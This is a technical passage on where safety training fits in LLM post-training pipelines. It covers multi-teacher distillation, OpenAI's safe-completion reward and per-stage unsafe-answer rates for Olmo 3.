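Even with a carefully chosen order, Yang and colleagues saw scores drift as they added more stages. To repair the losses, they added a distillation stage before RLHF. In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher. The student here was the current model, and its three teachers came from the same project:

- For maths, the teacher was the model as it stood after SFT, since some of the reinforcement learning had shortened the model's reasoning.
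- For human preferences, it was a copy of the SFT model that had gone through RLHF.
- For instruction following, tool use and science questions, it was a version saved from the earlier reinforcement learning stages.

Training then repeats four steps:

1. Draw a prompt from one domain's training data and select that domain's teacher.
2. Have the student write an answer.
3. For each token in the answer, compare the probability that the teacher gives it with the probability that the student gives it.
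4. Raise the student's probability for tokens that the teacher considers more likely, and lower it for tokens that the teacher considers less likely.

The score for token y_t, given the prompt and the answer so far, s_t, is

$$a_t=\log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid s_t)-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)$$

If the student assigns a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher assigns it 0.4, the score is log 2, or about 0.69, and the update makes the token more likely. If the teacher assigns it 0.05, the score is about −1.39 and the token becomes less likely. When the two probabilities are equal, the score is zero.

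Averaged over the student's next-token distribution, −a_t is the KL divergence from the student to the teacher. Distillation therefore uses the same quantity as the KL penalty in RLHF, but with no separate reward and with a different reference model for each domain. It is a form of replay in which the prompts come from all those domains and older models supply the feedback. In the earlier example of a model with one adjustable refusal rate, staging matched joint training only when the penalty covered both kinds of prompt.

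Distillation also works quickly, because it scores every token, while reinforcement learning typically gives one score to a whole answer. The table compares distillation with RLHF from the same starting point, on the two parts of ArenaHard v2.

| Training | Updates | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 71.5 | 40.6 |
| RLHF | 100 | 81.7 | 68.6 |
| RLHF | 160 | 80.7 | 71.2 |
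| Distillation | 52 | 85.5 | 71.0 |

Distillation matched or beat RLHF with a third as many updates. But one of its teachers had already been trained with RLHF, and the count of 52 updates doesn't include that teacher's training.

None of the three teachers specialised in safety. If the RLHF teacher trained on the same synthetic safety prompts as the later RLHF stage, distillation may have passed some of its refusals to the student, but the team did not report measuring this. A developer could add a safety-trained teacher and dangerous prompts. On those prompts, the teacher would give the opening words of a harmful answer a very low probability, and training would make the student less likely to produce those words.

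The Chinese company Zhipu AI uses almost the same method for its open-weight model *GLM-5* (2026), but at the very end of training. It runs SFT, then reinforcement learning on reasoning, on agent tasks and on general conversation. Because training for one objective after another can weaken earlier abilities, it then distils from the final models of earlier stages, on a mixture of those stages' prompts. A repair at the end can cover losses from every earlier stage, whereas in the NVIDIA pipeline four more stages follow the repair.

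The distillation only helps with refusals if its teachers and prompts include safety, and the description of GLM-5's stages doesn't mention safety. The general conversation stage aims at correctness, emotional intelligence and quality on specific tasks. The description shows that the developers consider forgetting a real problem, but they give no scores from before and after the distillation, so readers can't tell how well it works.

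### Merging everything into one reinforcement learning stage

DeepSeek has scheduled safety training differently for different models. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), R1's second round of reinforcement learning included safety prompts along with many other kinds. For *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the company merged training on reasoning, agent tasks and "human alignment" into one stage. Its researchers say this balances performance across domains and avoids the forgetting that multi-stage training often causes.

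This is the central argument for joint training, now made by the developer of a very large model. However, the researchers give no results from a staged version for comparison. It's also unclear how much of "human alignment" is about safety, since they say only that the reward for general tasks comes from a model that grades each answer against criteria written for that prompt.

The pipeline is only partly joint. Before the merged stage, DeepSeek trains a specialist model for each of several domains, including maths, programming and web search, and uses the specialists to generate training data for the final model. Models trained on this data score slightly below the specialists, and the merged stage closes the gap. Each specialist can be trained with the settings that suit its domain, which removes one of the main reasons for using separate stages. Some settings can also vary within the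 merged stage. The researchers found that the best KL penalty strength differs by domain, and that maths training sometimes works better without the penalty.

*DeepSeek-V4*, released in 2026, replaces DeepSeek's merged stage with distillation from several teachers, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026). NVIDIA, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek started from different schedules, but all now use distillation to combine the results of separate training runs. This suggests that neither strict staging nor one large mixture was fully satisfactory, at least for capabilities.

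### One reward for safety and helpfulness

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's safety training for GPT-5, which uses safety data in both SFT and reinforcement learning. Earlier OpenAI models learned either to comply with a request or to refuse it. The new method evaluates the model's answer instead, so the model can partly help with requests that could have either an innocent or a harmful purpose.

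To make the SFT data, the researchers give a reasoning model each prompt along with the relevant safety policy. The reasoning model chooses whether to answer fully, give general guidance without operational detail, or refuse with an explanation and alternatives. Another model then filters out unsafe answers. The new model trains on the remaining prompts, reasoning and answers without the policy text, so it learns to recall the policy without being shown it.

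In reinforcement learning, one reward model scores the answer's safety, s, and another its helpfulness, h, both from 0 to 1. The reward is

$$r=h\times s$$

A severe violation gets an s of 0, and a minor one gets something in between. An answer can earn a high h either by doing what the user asked or by offering useful alternatives. Suppose a user asks a borderline question about explosives, and the model considers four answers:

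| Answer | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Some operational detail | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| General guidance and safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |

When the reward is the helpfulness score multiplied by the safety score s, no amount of helpfulness can make up for a severe violation, as it could if the scores were added. On a harmless prompt, every ordinary answer has an s of 1, so the reward is just helpfulness. In this example, the product ranks a minor violation above a flat refusal, whereas Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization ranks any safe answer above any unsafe one. Multiplying the scores works best when the model can find an answer that is both safe and useful.

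To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models similar to o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe-completion training. They kept the architecture, the amount of safety training and the rest of the post-training data the same. They then sampled four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic.

The safe-completion model was safer on prompts with an unclear purpose and about equally safe on harmless and malicious ones. Among safe answers to malicious prompts, its average helpfulness was more than a point higher on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of that gain comes from the scale, which scores a flat refusal 1 and safety advice 2. The safety result is more informative because the model was both safer and more helpful on prompts with an unclear purpose.

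The experiment compares two kinds of safety training at the same point in the pipeline, so it doesn't show where safety training belongs. As in the small-scale results, changing what the safety data reward improved the balance between safety and helpfulness without changing the schedule.

### Safety after each stage of Olmo 3

The developers of Olmo 3 released the model from every training stage, so outside researchers could measure how safety changed between stages. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* tested the 7-billion-parameter versions on hazardous requests, 436 from SORRY-Bench and 1,200 from AILuminate. Both the Instruct branch, which became the ordinary assistant, and the Think branch, which reasons before answering, went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The first two columns give the share of final answers that a Claude model judged unsafe.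 The last column uses SORRY-Bench's own judge, which counts answers that fulfil the request and gives much higher rates.

| Version | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate | SORRY-Bench's own judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% | 55.4% |
| Instruct, SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% | 14.2% |
| Instruct, DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% | 24.9% |
| Instruct, reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 9.8% | 24.1% |
| Think, SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% | 34.9% |
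| Think, DPO | 12.2% | 18.2% | 46.3% |
| Think, reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 15.3% | 34.6% |

SFT greatly improved safety in both branches, and DPO then made both less safe on all three measures. Reinforcement learning clearly recovered some of the lost safety in the Think branch. In the Instruct branch, the apparent recovery on SORRY-Bench amounts to about six prompts, scores from SORRY-Bench's own judge showed almost no change, and the rate of unsafe answers on AILuminate rose slightly. The overall decline in safety after SFT is much more certain. On AILuminate, the finished Instruct model gave about 118 unsafe answers, compared with about 58 after SFT.

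Safety declined during DPO even though the Instruct branch's SFT and DPO data both included CoCoNot safety examples. The SFT data also contained WildGuardMix examples, which *How I Aligned Your Model* had to filter out before using the rest of the data for its own training. So mixing safety examples into a stage doesn't guarantee that safety holds during it. Perhaps the proportion of safety examples was too small, or the other pairs rewarded fuller answers too strongly. Retraining the DPO stage with more safety pairs, or with none, would help to separate these explanations.

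The developers also released experimental models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. They differ mainly in what the training covered:

| Reinforcement learning on | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 10.3% | 13.9% |
| A mixture | 20.2% | 25.8% |
| Code | 25.7% | 32.8% |
| Maths | 35.1% | 39.2% |
| General tasks | 55.7% | 59.3% |

These models did not start out safety-trained, so the results provide little evidence about how quickly refusals fade. But they do suggest that reinforcement learning's effect on safety depends on what it rewards. Training on general tasks left the model far less safe than the base model, while training on instruction following made it much safer.

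The safety gap between the two main branches could come from reasoning training, from differences in their data and objectives, or from reasoning at the time of answering, which can also make a model less safe. The researchers tested Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, which doesn't change the weights. Turning it on raised the unsafe rate from 31.7% to 40.8% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 18.3% to 20.0% in the 8-billion-parameter one. Some of the Think branch's higher unsafe rate could therefore come from how it answers rather than from a particular training stage.

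They also tried adding a safety stage to a finished reasoning model, VibeThinker-3B. Their method makes 30 slightly altered copies of the model, scores their answers, and moves the weights towards the copies that scored best. A second term pulls the weights back towards their starting values. They trained on 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts. The share of unsafe responses fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, close to the 10.5% of Qwen2.5-3B, on which VibeThinker is based, while accuracy on maths problems fell from 93.0% to 92.5%. Without the second term, the unsafe share fell only to 13.8%.

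This suggests that a short repair at the end needn't do much harm, but the VibeThinker experiment was a single run, and the same Claude model supplied the training rewards and judged the test. The experiment also had no adequate test of over-refusal, the most common harm from a short safety stage at the end. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which gave Qwen3-4B a separate safety stage, avoided the shared-model problem by using different models to judge the results.

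### What developers measure

The comparisons of training order that NVIDIA describes measure capabilities, and OpenAI's controlled experiment doesn't vary the schedule. A company's choice of schedule is therefore weak evidence that the schedule is good for safety. Checking times, answer lengths and maths scores all influenced NVIDIA's order, and a strong final model doesn't show that another order would have been worse.

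Measuring safety after each stage would help, and it takes far less compute than retraining a model in a different order, but an average of several safety tests can hide changes in refusals. Ettinger and colleagues tracked such an average while developing Olmo 3. It included refusals of harmful prompts, correct behaviour on XSTest (where refusing a harmless prompt counts against the model), a test of social bias, and multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, where wrong answers counted as safe. If a stage made the model refuse fewer harmful requests but also fewer harmless ones, the average could stay level. To find out whether a stage weakened refusals of harmful requests, a developer has to look at the scores for harmful and harmless prompts separately.
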